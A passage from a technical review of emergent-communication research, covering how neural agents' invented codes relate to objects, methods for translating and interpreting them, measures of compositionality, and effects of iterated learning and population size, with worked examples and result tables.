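| Learned through the game | 94% | 1.50 | 72% | 2.00 |

When both players saw the same photograph, they played best with the encoder that learned through the game, but their code scored barely above the floor for how closely it related to objects. The encoder pre-trained on human labels gave the most object-related code, though its score of 1.86 is still much closer to that of a hash than to that of a vocabulary of object names. Bouchacourt and Baroni's players also had a pre-trained encoder, which gave them information about objects but didn't require them to use it.

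The last two columns show the effect of changing the game so that each player saw its own altered copy of the target, as in SimCLR. A hash of exact pixels no longer worked, and the learned encoder nearly matched the pre-trained one on class while playing much better. Much of the message still has nothing to do with class, since a message about class alone would put the target in the listener's top five 36% of the time, and the learned encoder's messages did so 98% of the time. Mihai and Hare concede that the rest could be colour and pose or just a more robust hash.

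Dessì and colleagues ran the noise test on their own players. After training on unaltered photographs, players with separate encoders identified the right noise image 43.4% of the time, and those with a shared encoder 84.7%. After training on altered copies, both fell to 0.8%, the rate expected from guessing. Failing on noise doesn't prove that the symbols mean anything, so Dessì and colleagues also compared the symbols with the human labels of the photographs. Players trained on altered copies with separate encoders scored 0.58 on normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1. This score overstates the match, because random symbols would already score about 0.5 with 2,048 symbols, 1,000 labels and only 50,000 test images, but the match was above chance in a permutation test. It was also above chance for the players who scored 43.4% on noise, so a code can correspond to objects to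 some degree and still work on images without them.

Where symbols did track content, they rarely matched single English words. Some of the most common symbols referred to birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) likewise found that symbols used for photographs of faces correspond to groups of attributes that tend to occur together.

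The encoder can also influence which property of an object the messages carry. In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) used computer-generated objects that differ in colour, size and shape. They pre-trained encoders to represent objects as similar when they shared a particular one of these properties, then measured the share of the uncertainty about each property that a message removes. On this measure, the colour-only code in the four-object game scores 1 for colour and 0 for shape. Messages scored 0.868 on average for the property the encoder favoured and 0.468 for the others. The speaker's bias mattered more than the listener's. An encoder without any deliberate bias favoured colour, and so did the resulting code, so an observer might easily mistake this preference for a finding about communication.

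Even without images, players transmit only what the game requires. In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2019), each object had five features with four possible values each, and the listener chose between two objects. The players won 98.6% of rounds with about 50 symbols for some 1,000 objects. Their messages mostly conveyed three of the features, which varied from run to run. The players had little to gain from conveying more, because a distractor matches the target on three features only once in 64 times, so a code for just those three would win 99.2% of rounds. When one feature had the same value in 75% of objects, the players almost entirely ignored it.

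### Matching messages to phrases by belief

If a code has no obvious relation to human categories, one way to read it is to translate it. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, worked with agents that exchange vectors of real numbers, and collected phrases from people who had played the same games or described the same images. Their principle is that two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker saw. Let x_a be the speaker's observation and x_b the listener's. The belief that message z produces is β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b), which follows by Bayes' rule from how often the speaker sends z in each situation. The mismatch between z and a human phrase z′ is

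q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ],

averaged over situations in which both are likely, and the translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q. In the orderly four-object code, *aa* makes the listener certain of a red circle. The phrase "red" leaves two objects equally likely, a mismatch of 1 bit, and "red circle" has a mismatch of zero. In the colour-only code, *aa* translates as "red". The method always returns the nearest phrase, however poor, so a translation needs its q beside it.

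Andreas and colleagues considered matching the listener's actions instead, but used an example to argue against it. One language has a word for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees the right lever but gives the listener a false belief, while "many" is true but may lead to the wrong lever. They chose to keep the listener's beliefs true, and proved that if q is at most D (in natural logarithms) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a listener that acts optimally on its beliefs loses at most √(2D) in expected reward.

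The translations were tested by giving a listener a translated message and two possible situations, and asking which one the speaker had been in. This is the right kind of test because a fluent but uninformative phrase fails it. The listener was a model fitted to human data, and it agreed with real people 77% to 83% of the time, depending on the game. On colours and photographs of birds, belief matching beat both random translation and a standard method that picks the phrase people most often use in the same situations. In a game where two cars that can't see each other must cross without colliding, the listener chose correctly only 57% of the time with belief matching, against 50% with random translations and 77% with messages between people.

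Success at driving was far less informative, since pairs completed the game 67% of the time with belief-matched translations and 64% with random ones. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) makes the general point that agents can learn to coordinate even when they interpret the same signals differently.

### Translation without paired examples

Andreas and colleagues needed people to provide phrases for the same game. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used only separate sets of emergent messages and English image captions. Their system starts from a pre-trained language model and trains on both sets. In back-translation, it translates a message into English and back, and is trained to recover the original. It also learns to repair sentences with missing or shuffled words.

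The messages came from games that each had ten candidate photographs and differed only in the choice of distractors. If the target was a giraffe, the distractors might be other giraffes, other animals, random pictures, or pictures each from a different category. Each message had six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. Levy and colleagues scored each translation against the closest of five human captions using BLEU (here out of 100), and against the photograph using CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image.

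| Distractors | Correct picks | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Same broad category | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| (Untrained players) | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that a code is easier to translate when the candidates are semantically diverse. Their best result supports this, but random distractors, which are also diverse, gave a lower BLEU than distractors from the target's own category. They attribute the good same-category result to a simpler code, which used only 56% of the available symbols. Diversity is therefore at most one of two influences on how easily a code can be translated, along with the code's simplicity.

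Human captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations close a little under a third of the gap between untrained players and people. The translations also contain many invented details. For a photograph of a woman with a tennis racket, the message was one symbol followed by five copies of another, and the translation was "A man on a court with a tennis racket." Most of that sentence must come from the translator's knowledge of captions. When tested on Chinese captions, the same system described two zebras as a herd of elephants crossing a green field. It scored 5.65 on Chinese, lower than on any of the emergent codes, but it had fewer Chinese captions to learn from.

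The comparison with untrained players does not show whether a translation is faithful or just a plausible caption. None of the word sequences in the translations of untrained players' messages occurred in the training captions, so the system did not even produce caption-like English. A better control would score each translation against the captions of a different photograph and subtract that from its score against the right photograph's captions. The most direct test is to give the translation to a person or an independent model and ask them to pick the right photograph from the same ten. Their success rate should approach the players' 70% to 80% if the English preserves the message, and stay near the 10% expected by chance if it is a stock caption.

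For future work, Levy and colleagues propose a related check, which is to translate a message into English and back and see whether the original listener still understands it. This check would be weaker because back-translation rewards the system for making messages recoverable. The system could learn to write "blue shirt" for a certain symbol, whatever anyone in the picture is wearing.

The researchers also examined the messages without a translator, using photographs that contain a single kind of object. For 67% of messages, more than half of the photographs that prompted the message belonged to one broad category, but that share exceeded 90% for only 23% of messages. These results suggest a weaker link between messages and categories than the fluent translations do, and are probably more accurate.

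### Extracting rules

In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) look for regularities between symbols and known attributes without using English. Their algorithm groups messages by the value of an attribute, finds the positions where every message in a group has the same symbol, and discards positions where the symbol is the same in all messages. In the orderly four-object code, every message for a red object has *a* in first place and every message for a blue one has *b*, which gives a rule for colour.

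They applied it to drawings of two shapes in some spatial relation. For one type of encoder, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The other three carried information about the shapes, such as whether both were filled, and the algorithm found no rule for the spatial relation. The players were right in only 23.5% of rounds, so the code may well have left the relation out, but the failure to find a rule doesn't prove that it did. In the scrambled four-object code, circles are *aa* and *bb* and squares are *ab* and *ba*. No position is constant for either shape, yet the messages identify the shape perfectly. The measure that Ohmer and colleagues used would detect this information, since it doesn't depend on where the information is in the message.

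On cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects, the players were right about 95% of the time, and the algorithm found 12 to 25 rules per speaker. For at least one speaker, each rule tied nearly a whole message to a single value, such as skateboarding. Such a message could refer to skateboarding or to grey concrete, because the algorithm can report only attributes that people have labelled. If the message were a hash of the background, the algorithm would report it under whichever label occurs with that background. A rule that captures the meaning should predict the message for a new image that shows a skateboard but no concrete. Putting the same symbols into another message should also make the listener more likely to choose images with skateboards.

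## When do invented codes become compositional?

All 24 perfect codes in the four-object game earn the same reward, so whatever makes a code compositional must lie in the channel, the objects or the way the networks learn. To find it, researchers first need to measure how compositional a code is, and the available measures often give conflicting results.

### Four measures

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, point out that almost any code counts as compositional if meaning only has to be a function of the parts and their arrangement, because some function will always fit. They use a narrower definition, naïve compositionality, in which each symbol refers to one element of the input, whatever other symbols accompany it. A "symbol" may be a symbol in a particular position, so the orderly code, in which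 *a* in first place always means red, qualifies.

Topographic similarity, the most common measure, compares two distances for every pair of objects. The first is the number of attributes on which the objects differ. The second is the edit distance between their messages, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two distances across all pairs. In the four-object game, four of the six pairs of objects differ in one attribute and two differ in both (red circle and blue square, red square and blue circle). Likewise, four pairs of messages are at distance 1 and two are at distance 2 (*aa* and *bb*, *ab* and *ba*). A code scores 1 if objects that differ in both attributes have messages at distance 2. There are 8 such codes, because the red circle can have any of four messages, which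 fixes the blue square's, and the red square can then have either of the remaining two. In each of these codes, one position gives the colour and the other the shape. In the other 16 codes, objects that differ in both attributes never have messages at distance 2, and the score is −0.5.

Chaabouni and colleagues added two measures that look for particular kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement checks whether each position in the message is about a single attribute:

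posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

Here sⱼ is the symbol in position j, I is mutual information, a₁ and a₂ are the attributes with the highest and second-highest mutual information with sⱼ, and H is entropy. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces the symbol at each position with the number of times each symbol occurs. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, as in "cats and dogs".

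| Code | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly (and 7 like it) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scrambled (and 15 like it) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The orderly code scores zero on the last measure because *a* means red in first position and circle in second, so the number of *a*'s gives equal information about both attributes. The scrambled code scores higher because its circles are *aa* and *bb*, so the number of *a*'s determines the shape.

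Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a fourth measure, tree reconstruction error. The researcher specifies the parts of each object, a distance between messages, and a rule for combining pieces of message. A program then searches for the piece to represent each part, such as "red" or "circle", so that the combined pieces come as close as possible to the real messages. The error is the average remaining distance, and zero means the code is perfectly compositional under that rule. Suppose the rule puts a colour symbol before a shape symbol, and the distance is the number of wrong symbols. The orderly code then has an error of 0 and the scrambled code 0.5, because any symbol chosen for "circle" is wrong for one of the two circles. The researcher has to restrict the rule in advance, because if any function were allowed, a lookup table would give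 every code an error of zero.

A speaker that always sends *aa* also has an error of zero, so the measure means little without the success rate. Andreas trained 100 pairs of players on a reconstruction game with two objects per round and withheld a third of the combinations for testing. Codes with a lower error lost less reward on new combinations (a correlation of 0.50 between error and lost reward). They also earned less reward overall (0.57 between error and reward), largely because many of them were trivial codes like the one that always sends *aa*.

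### How rare compositional codes are

One in three perfect codes for the four objects is compositional, but the share is this high only because the game is so small. With two attributes of three values and three symbols, there are nine objects, nine messages and 9! = 362,880 perfect codes. A compositional code uses each position for one attribute. There are 2 ways to match positions to attributes and 3! = 6 ways to assign symbols to each attribute's values, so 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 perfect codes are compositional, or one in 5,040. With four values and four symbols, the share is 1,152 in 16!, about one in 18 billion. Training doesn't pick perfect codes with equal probability, but something has to strongly favour the compositional ones for them to appear at all.

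### Leaving the players no alternative

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied how the channel affects whether a code becomes compositional, using three versions of a game. The game has 64 objects, each with a colour, a style and a shape, and each of these attributes has four possible values. The answerer sees an object, while the questioner sees only a task, such as "colour and shape". In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner must then give the object's values for both attributes. The researchers trained both players with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects. The players reached 100% accuracy on those objects in all three versions, but their accuracy on the remaining objects differed greatly between versions.

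| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

Kottur and colleagues found that when the agents had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, a code that did not extend to new objects. They expected three question symbols (one per attribute) and twelve answer symbols (one per value) to be enough to produce a compositional code. Instead, the questioner revealed its whole task in the first round and the answerer spread its reply over both rounds, so the second symbol meant nothing without the first. Every symbol acquired a stable meaning only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory of the first round. For example, the questioner used X to ask for the colour, and the answerer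 used 1 in reply to X to mean blue.

These last constraints practically determine the result. Assume that the questioner chooses its questions from the task alone. Asking the same question twice is useless, because an answerer without memory gives the same reply. Each of the three pairs of attributes therefore needs its own pair of question symbols, and three symbols form exactly three pairs. Two replies from four symbols allow 16 combinations, just enough for the 16 possible answers to a task, so the replies can carry no other information. If the questioner uses symbol X for both the colour-shape task and the colour-style task, the reply to X can depend only on colour. A compositional code is thus the only perfect code for all 64 objects, whereas either constraint alone would have allowed others. The experiment is good evidence that agents can find a compositional code when no other perfect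 code exists, but weak evidence that they prefer one.

According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), Resnick and colleagues found that compositionality depends on a middle range, because too little bandwidth rules out a compositional code and too much capacity lets the networks memorise instead.

### Generalisation without measured structure

A compositional code is useful partly because it should let players describe combinations they have never met. To test this, Chaabouni and colleagues trained players on 90% of the possible objects to more than 99.9% accuracy, then tested them on the remaining 10%. They usually did ten runs for each combination of object set, vocabulary and message length. Generalisation improved strongly with the number of possible objects (a rank correlation of 0.86). Players with 100 possible objects failed completely on new ones, while players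 with 10,000 were nearly perfect.

Generalisation depended on the variety of the data as well as the amount. In one comparison the players always had 10,000 objects with two attributes, but each attribute had 100, 140 or 200 possible values. Accuracy on new objects fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8%, as each value appeared with a smaller share of the other attribute's values. The poor generalisation that Kottur and colleagues found with large vocabularies may therefore be partly due to their using only 64 objects.

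More surprisingly, compositionality hardly mattered. Accuracy on new objects correlated significantly with any of the three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as chance would produce. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with ten runs or fewer per setting, only a correlation of around 0.8 would have been significant. The results from one setting, with two attributes of 100 values each, are more convincing. Among codes that were more than 98% accurate on new objects, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72.

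Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed one of the better-structured codes, which used three-symbol messages and had a positional disentanglement of 0.70. When they scrambled everything but the third symbol, the listener still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. With only the second symbol intact, it got the second attribute right 68% of the time. The first symbol did not correspond to a single attribute, and the listener used it to resolve cases that the other two left ambiguous.

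Codes with high positional disentanglement usually generalised well. Of those that scored above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new objects. Only 11% of the codes that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity were as accurate. Structured codes were also easier to teach. The researchers froze speakers whose codes generalised and trained new listeners from scratch. In the setting with 100 values, the correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for listeners of the same design and 0.35 for listeners with a different kind of network. Ease of teaching could matter a great deal when a code passes through successive learners, as in iterated learning.

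*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) questions the premise that these codes lack structure, since players can use them to describe thousands of objects they have never seen. It argues that invented codes vary in ways that hide their compositionality from the usual measures. Synonyms are a simple example, and natural languages are compositional despite having many of them. If both *a* and *c* in first place mean red in the orderly four-object code, so that the red circle is *aa* and the red square *cb*, every symbol still has one meaning in its position, but topographic similarity falls from 1 to 0.71 and positional disentanglement from 1 to 0.67.

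### Is compositionality worth having?

Kharitonov and Baroni argued that the benefits of compositionality depend on the task. They wrote two codes by hand for objects with two attributes, i₁ and i₂, of 31 values each. The compositional code sends the two values as they are. The entangled code sends i₁ − i₂ and i₁ + i₂, both modulo 31, so the listener needs both symbols to recover either attribute. They then trained new listeners on one code or the other.

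When the task was to reproduce the attributes, listeners with the compositional code were right on 97% of new objects and those with the entangled code on 8%. When the task was to report the difference and the sum, the figures were 6% and 97%, respectively. In a third task, which required a different linear combination of the attributes, both codes scored 0%. Listeners needed about 5 passes through the data to learn a task with the code that matched it, and about 20 with the other code.

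Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that researchers should perhaps give up compositionality as a goal and aim directly for fast learning and generalisation. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a code helps when the parts of its messages match the parts of the task. The entangled code is compositional for a listener that must output a sum and a difference, since each symbol supplies exactly one of them. In the ordinary reconstruction game, the same kind of match favours naïve compositionality by a wide margin. Their argument is stronger for games with photographs, where nobody knows how the listener's network divides an image into parts, and those parts may not be the attributes that people label.

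The entangled code failed badly at reproducing the attributes, which remains odd because Chaabouni and colleagues found hard-to-interpret codes that generalised almost perfectly. Kharitonov and Baroni's listeners had to learn a fixed code, whereas a speaker and listener that learn together can settle on a code that suits the listener's network, even if no simple measure detects any order in it.

### Two losses in one

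The influence of the listener on the code can be made exact. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that the loss in a reconstruction game has two parts. With π and ρ again the speaker's and the listener's policies, both players minimise the cross-entropy

L = −Σₓ p(x) Σₘ π(m | x) log ρ(x | m).

The overall probability of message m is π(m) = Σₓ p(x) π(m | x). By Bayes' rule, someone who knew the speaker's policy perfectly would, on receiving m, give x the probability q(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / π(m). Replacing p(x) π(m | x) with π(m) q(x | m) gives

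L = −Σₘ π(m) Σₓ q(x | m) log ρ(x | m).

Since log ρ = log q − log(q/ρ), the sum splits in two:

L = H(X | M) + Σₘ π(m) KL( q(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) ).

The first term is the information loss, the uncertainty about the object that remains after the best possible reading of the message. It is zero if every object has its own message. The second is the co-adaptation loss, the gap between the best possible reading and the listener's actual one. Suppose an untrained listener gives each of the four objects a probability of 1/4. With the orderly code, the information loss is 0 bits and the co-adaptation loss is 2 bits. With the colour-only code, each is 1 bit. The total is 2 bits in both cases, but training the listener can remove all of it with the orderly code and only half with the colour-only code.

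The speaker's weights affect both terms, but the listener's affect only the second, the co-adaptation loss. If the listener were always perfect, this loss would be zero and all 24 perfect codes would be equally good for the speaker. Any pressure towards structure in this game therefore has to come from the co-adaptation loss, which depends on how easily a listener still in training can decode the messages.

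Rita and colleagues tested this with objects that have six attributes of ten values each, which gives a million possible objects, and trained the players on only 4,000 of them. To separate the two losses, they froze the players and trained a fresh listener to interpret the speaker's messages as well as possible. The fresh listener's loss estimates the information loss, and subtracting it from the original listener's loss gives the co-adaptation loss. Under the usual training, the information loss soon fell to nearly zero on both training and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The players had overfitted by agreeing on a way to communicate about the training objects that didn't extend to the others. Removing the co-adaptation term from the speaker's loss lowered generalisation by about 15 points.

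Keeping the listener from memorising worked. In the most effective versions, the researchers replaced the listener with an untrained one after each update of the speaker and trained the new listener for a limited time. They measured generalisation as a separate listener's average accuracy per attribute on new objects.

| Training of the listener | Accuracy per attribute | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
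|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous (the usual method) | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, with a penalty on large weights and without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Restarted, stopped when accuracy on validation objects peaks | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Restarted, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

About 50 to 250 steps per restart gave good results. With fewer steps the players learned too little, and with more they overfitted again. This fits the idea that a listener can memorise any code given unlimited training, but needs a code with regularities to do well when training is limited.

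Generalisation and topographic similarity rose and fell together across these runs, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues had found no correlation. Rita and colleagues suggest that the usual training always overfits, so the codes vary too little for a correlation to show. The amount of data may matter just as much, because Chaabouni and colleagues trained on 90% of all objects and Rita and colleagues on under 1%. The correlation also does not prove that structure caused the better generalisation, since limiting the listener could have improved both separately. In games with photographs, stopping the listener early improved generalisation without corresponding gains in topographic similarity. With a hundredth of the usual training images, it raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.69 on faces and from 0.51 to 0.64 on everyday photographs.

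### What the measures miss

The scrambled four-object code follows a rule, though it looks disorderly. An *a* in second position means circle after *a* and square after *b*. Human languages also have words whose contribution depends on their neighbours. For example, "good" adds something different to "cook" than to "climber". In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) call a code non-trivially compositional when a phrase's meaning is more than the overlap of its parts' meanings. They wrote nine codes for coloured shapes, some with features such as negation, word order and dependence on context, and applied seven measures. Only tree reconstruction error detected compositionality in all the non-trivial codes. They computed it with a rule that applies a learned linear transformation to each part and adds the results. Even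 that rule leaves an error for the scrambled code, because adding a colour part to a shape part cannot make the second symbol's meaning depend on the first.

In speech, a small stock of sounds makes up every word, and the sounds of a word like "cat" mean nothing separately. Linguists call this double articulation. Nothing like it can arise in most experiments, because the players have enough symbols for every attribute value to have its own. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) gave the players only eight distinct characters and messages nine characters long. In one game, the objects had three attributes of 16 values. In others, one attribute had 42 values, like a set of verb roots, and the rest had a few each, like tense and person.

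Gilberti and colleagues first tested the measures on codes they had written themselves. A perfectly regular code, which gave each value its own string of characters and joined the strings in a fixed order, scored only 0.63 on topographic similarity and 0.08 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement. A score well below 1 on a small alphabet therefore doesn't show that a code is irregular. To find the meaningful strings in other codes, Gilberti and colleagues repeatedly merged the most frequent pair of neighbouring characters into a new unit, then checked whether the units were more closely tied to attributes than single characters were. On average, the units in the players' codes passed this check, but random codes passed it too, some by a wide margin. The method also found meaningful units in up to 76% of samples of Spanish verb forms but at most 8% of Arabic ones, because Arabic puts its grammatical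 vowels between the consonants of the root. It would therefore miss a similar system if a pair of players invented one.

The invented codes resembled human languages in what they merged. The Spanish ending *-amos* expresses person, number and tense at once, but languages rarely merge a verb's root with its grammar, as English does in "went". In the game with 42 roots, two tenses and three persons, six of eight codes merged tense with person most strongly. Merging these two takes 2 × 3 = 6 strings instead of 2 + 3 = 5, whereas merging the root with tense would raise the number from 44 to 84. Gilberti and colleagues also penalised messages that put two even-numbered or two odd-numbered characters side by side, a crude imitation of sounds that are hard to pronounce together. The codes then broke into fewer, longer units, but they concede that strict alternation may just make any message easier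 to compress.

*CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) tries to produce compositional codes by training the players in two steps. First, the speaker uses words from a learned list to describe several targets that share exactly one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square. Since the targets have only blue in common, a name for one particular object is useless. The players then move on to objects that need several words. On synthetic objects with five attributes, they were right on 100% of new combinations without further training, compared with 25% for players who skipped the first step. On pictures of coloured shapes, the figures were 99% and 26%. When the first step used a single target, the code lost almost all its structure.

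Their method gives the players much of the answer, because the researchers choose which property the targets share, provide exactly as many words as there are properties, and fix the number of words per message. Results on real photographs were less conclusive. The experiment also shows again that a code's score depends on the measure used. The code for the five-attribute objects scored 1.00 or close to it on four measures but 0.05 on positional disentanglement, because the speaker sends its words in no particular order.

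Results like these are a reason to test generalisation directly, since that is what compositionality is supposed to provide. *Math Takes Two* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use eight symbols to describe arrays of objects, tests whether they can communicate quantities they have not met before, without comparing their code with any grammar. Generalisation and compositionality can even conflict. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* reports an experiment by Nikolaus in which letting the listener signal that it had not understood improved generalisation but made the code less compositional.

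## How do population size and teaching across generations shape a code?

Most of the codes described so far developed between one speaker and one listener who stayed partners throughout. Whole communities share human languages, and each generation learns them anew. Studies of people suggest that both conditions make languages more regular, and researchers have tried to reproduce these effects with neural networks.

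### What happens among people

*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of about 2,000 languages in which larger communities tended to have simpler grammars. It also describes an experiment in which Limor Raviv and colleagues divided 150 people into groups of different sizes and had them invent languages in a speaker-listener game. Larger groups developed simpler and more consistent languages. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Community size matters when people create a new language* reports that small groups also differed more from one another, with some never developing a systematic grammar and others doing very well.

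There are at least two explanations. Fay and Ellison (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*, propose that larger groups produce more variants, and that the easiest to learn survive. *The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* points instead to the difficulty of communicating in a large community, where people meet more strangers and more variation. "Large" groups in the laboratory can be very small, though; Fay and Ellison's had only eight members.

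Teaching across generations shapes a code through iterated learning, which Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tested in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* with people who learned artificial languages. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* explains that each learner hears only a limited part of the language. In simulations, languages that start out random become compositional because random ones don't survive this bottleneck.

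In the four-object game, suppose a learner hears the messages for every object except the blue square, and assumes that the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape. From the orderly code it hears *aa*, *ab* and *ba*, and correctly infers that the blue square is *bb*. From the scrambled code it hears *aa*, *ab* and *bb*. The message for the only other blue object begins with *b* and the message for the only other square ends with *b*, so the learner again chooses *bb*, which already means the blue circle. The learner therefore passes on the orderly code unchanged but adds an ambiguity to the scrambled one.

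The bottleneck alone could therefore lead to a language with one word for everything, which is easy to learn but useless. Learners also need a reason to keep meanings distinct. In *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017) added an artificial one by limiting how often a learner could reuse a word. The languages stayed expressive but did not become compositional, so in the next experiment two people in each generation had to communicate with the language. Neural versions of iterated learning also combine teaching with playing the communication game.

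### Teaching fresh networks

Teaching across generations can make a code more structured only if networks find structured codes easier to learn. Li and Bowling (2019) tested this in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, using 32 objects (eight colours and four shapes) and two-symbol messages. They wrote one perfectly compositional code and 100 codes that assigned the same messages to objects at random, then taught each code to 30 untrained listeners. The listeners learned the compositional code much faster.

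Li and Bowling then used this preference to shape a code. A speaker played for 300,000 training steps, and every 6,000 steps they replaced its listener with an untrained one. In the control condition, the speaker kept the same listener throughout. Speakers in both conditions ended with about 97% success, but topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. The codes also became easier to teach over time with replacement and harder without it. The 0.08 difference is reliable because they ran each condition 1,000 times, but the average code was still far from compositional.

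Replacing listeners gradually worked less well. With ten listeners replaced one at a time, topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56, whereas replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. Li and Bowling argue that the speaker needs a sharp drop in reward. Replacing a lone listener cuts the success rate to 20%, which is chance with five candidates, while replacing one of ten cuts it only to about 82%. When the reward collapses, the entropy bonus counts for more, so the speaker tries other messages and may find some that are easier to learn. With the bonus halved, the speaker explored too little for new listeners to make a visible difference.

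Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, replaced the speaker as well, so the code had to pass from one network to another. They ran their algorithm for 80 generations in their main experiments, and each generation has four steps.

1. Start with an untrained speaker and an untrained listener.
2. Teach the speaker with cross-entropy on object-message pairs from the previous generation, for a limited number of steps. Then train the listener briefly with REINFORCE on the new speaker's messages.
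3. Let the two play the reference game together, with both learning by REINFORCE. This removes ambiguous messages, because they lose rounds.
4. Show the speaker every object and record its messages as lessons for the next generation.

The bottleneck here is mainly the length of the lessons, since the recorded data can cover every object. Ren and colleagues found that a speaker learning an unstructured code for a time produces messages that are more structured than the ones it is taught, because it picks up regularities before exceptions. With enough training it copies the exceptions too. If teaching stops after the speaker has learned the regularities but before it has learned the exceptions, each generation's code can be slightly more regular than the last. The researchers varied the number of teaching steps and averaged the results over the last ten generations.

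| Teaching steps for the speaker | Average reward | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| 200 | 0.828 | 0.706 |
| 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.935 |
| 8,000 | 0.949 | 0.837 |

With too few training steps, the next generation learns nothing from the previous one, and with too many it also learns the errors. The new networks also communicated better about objects they had not seen in training. Ren and colleagues withheld 8 or 32 of the game's 64 objects to test this.

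| Replaced each generation | Success on 8 new objects | Success on 32 new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Listener only | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Speaker only | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| Both | 84.7% | 55.8% |

Replacing only the listener, as Li and Bowling did, raised topographic similarity here too but did not improve success on new objects. Most of the benefit required a new speaker, which has to reconstruct the code from lessons rather than adjust an old one. Across many settings, topographic similarity and success on new objects correlated at 0.928. However, some of those settings had as few as 60 steps of teaching, too few for a code to survive. Part of the correlation therefore probably comes from runs that failed on both measures.

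The outcome of iterated learning also depends on the form in which the networks receive the objects. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), the meanings were pairs of numbers. Compositional codes came to dominate when the network received the two numbers separately, and highly regular codes appeared when it received an image, but neither kind developed with a "bag" encoding. Teaching amplifies whatever the network learns first, which may not be the structure a person would choose.

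### More agents in the same generation

Researchers usually build a population by training several speakers and several listeners and pairing them at random at each step. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) did this with 1, 10 and 50 speaker-listener pairs, using photographs of objects (ImageNet) and of celebrities' faces (CelebA). The listener chose among up to 1,024 candidates. Each message had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, so about ten trillion messages were possible.

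Training was unstable at first when the listener had to choose among many candidates. Average training accuracy was 98.9% with 20 candidates but 76.0% with 1,024. A KL penalty that kept the speaker close to a moving average of its own past versions raised these accuracies to 99.8% and 98.3%. The number of training candidates made little difference when the listener had 16 candidates at test time, since pairs trained on few or many all scored above 99.7%. But with 1,024 candidates at test time, pairs trained on 64 scored 87.4% and pairs trained on 1,024 scored 96.1%.

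Adding agents had no consistent effect. Chaabouni and colleagues compared populations with the best of ten separately trained pairs, because anyone with the compute to train ten pairs together could instead train them separately and keep the best. The table shows accuracy on new photographs.

| Agents | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten | 90.7% | 97.6% |
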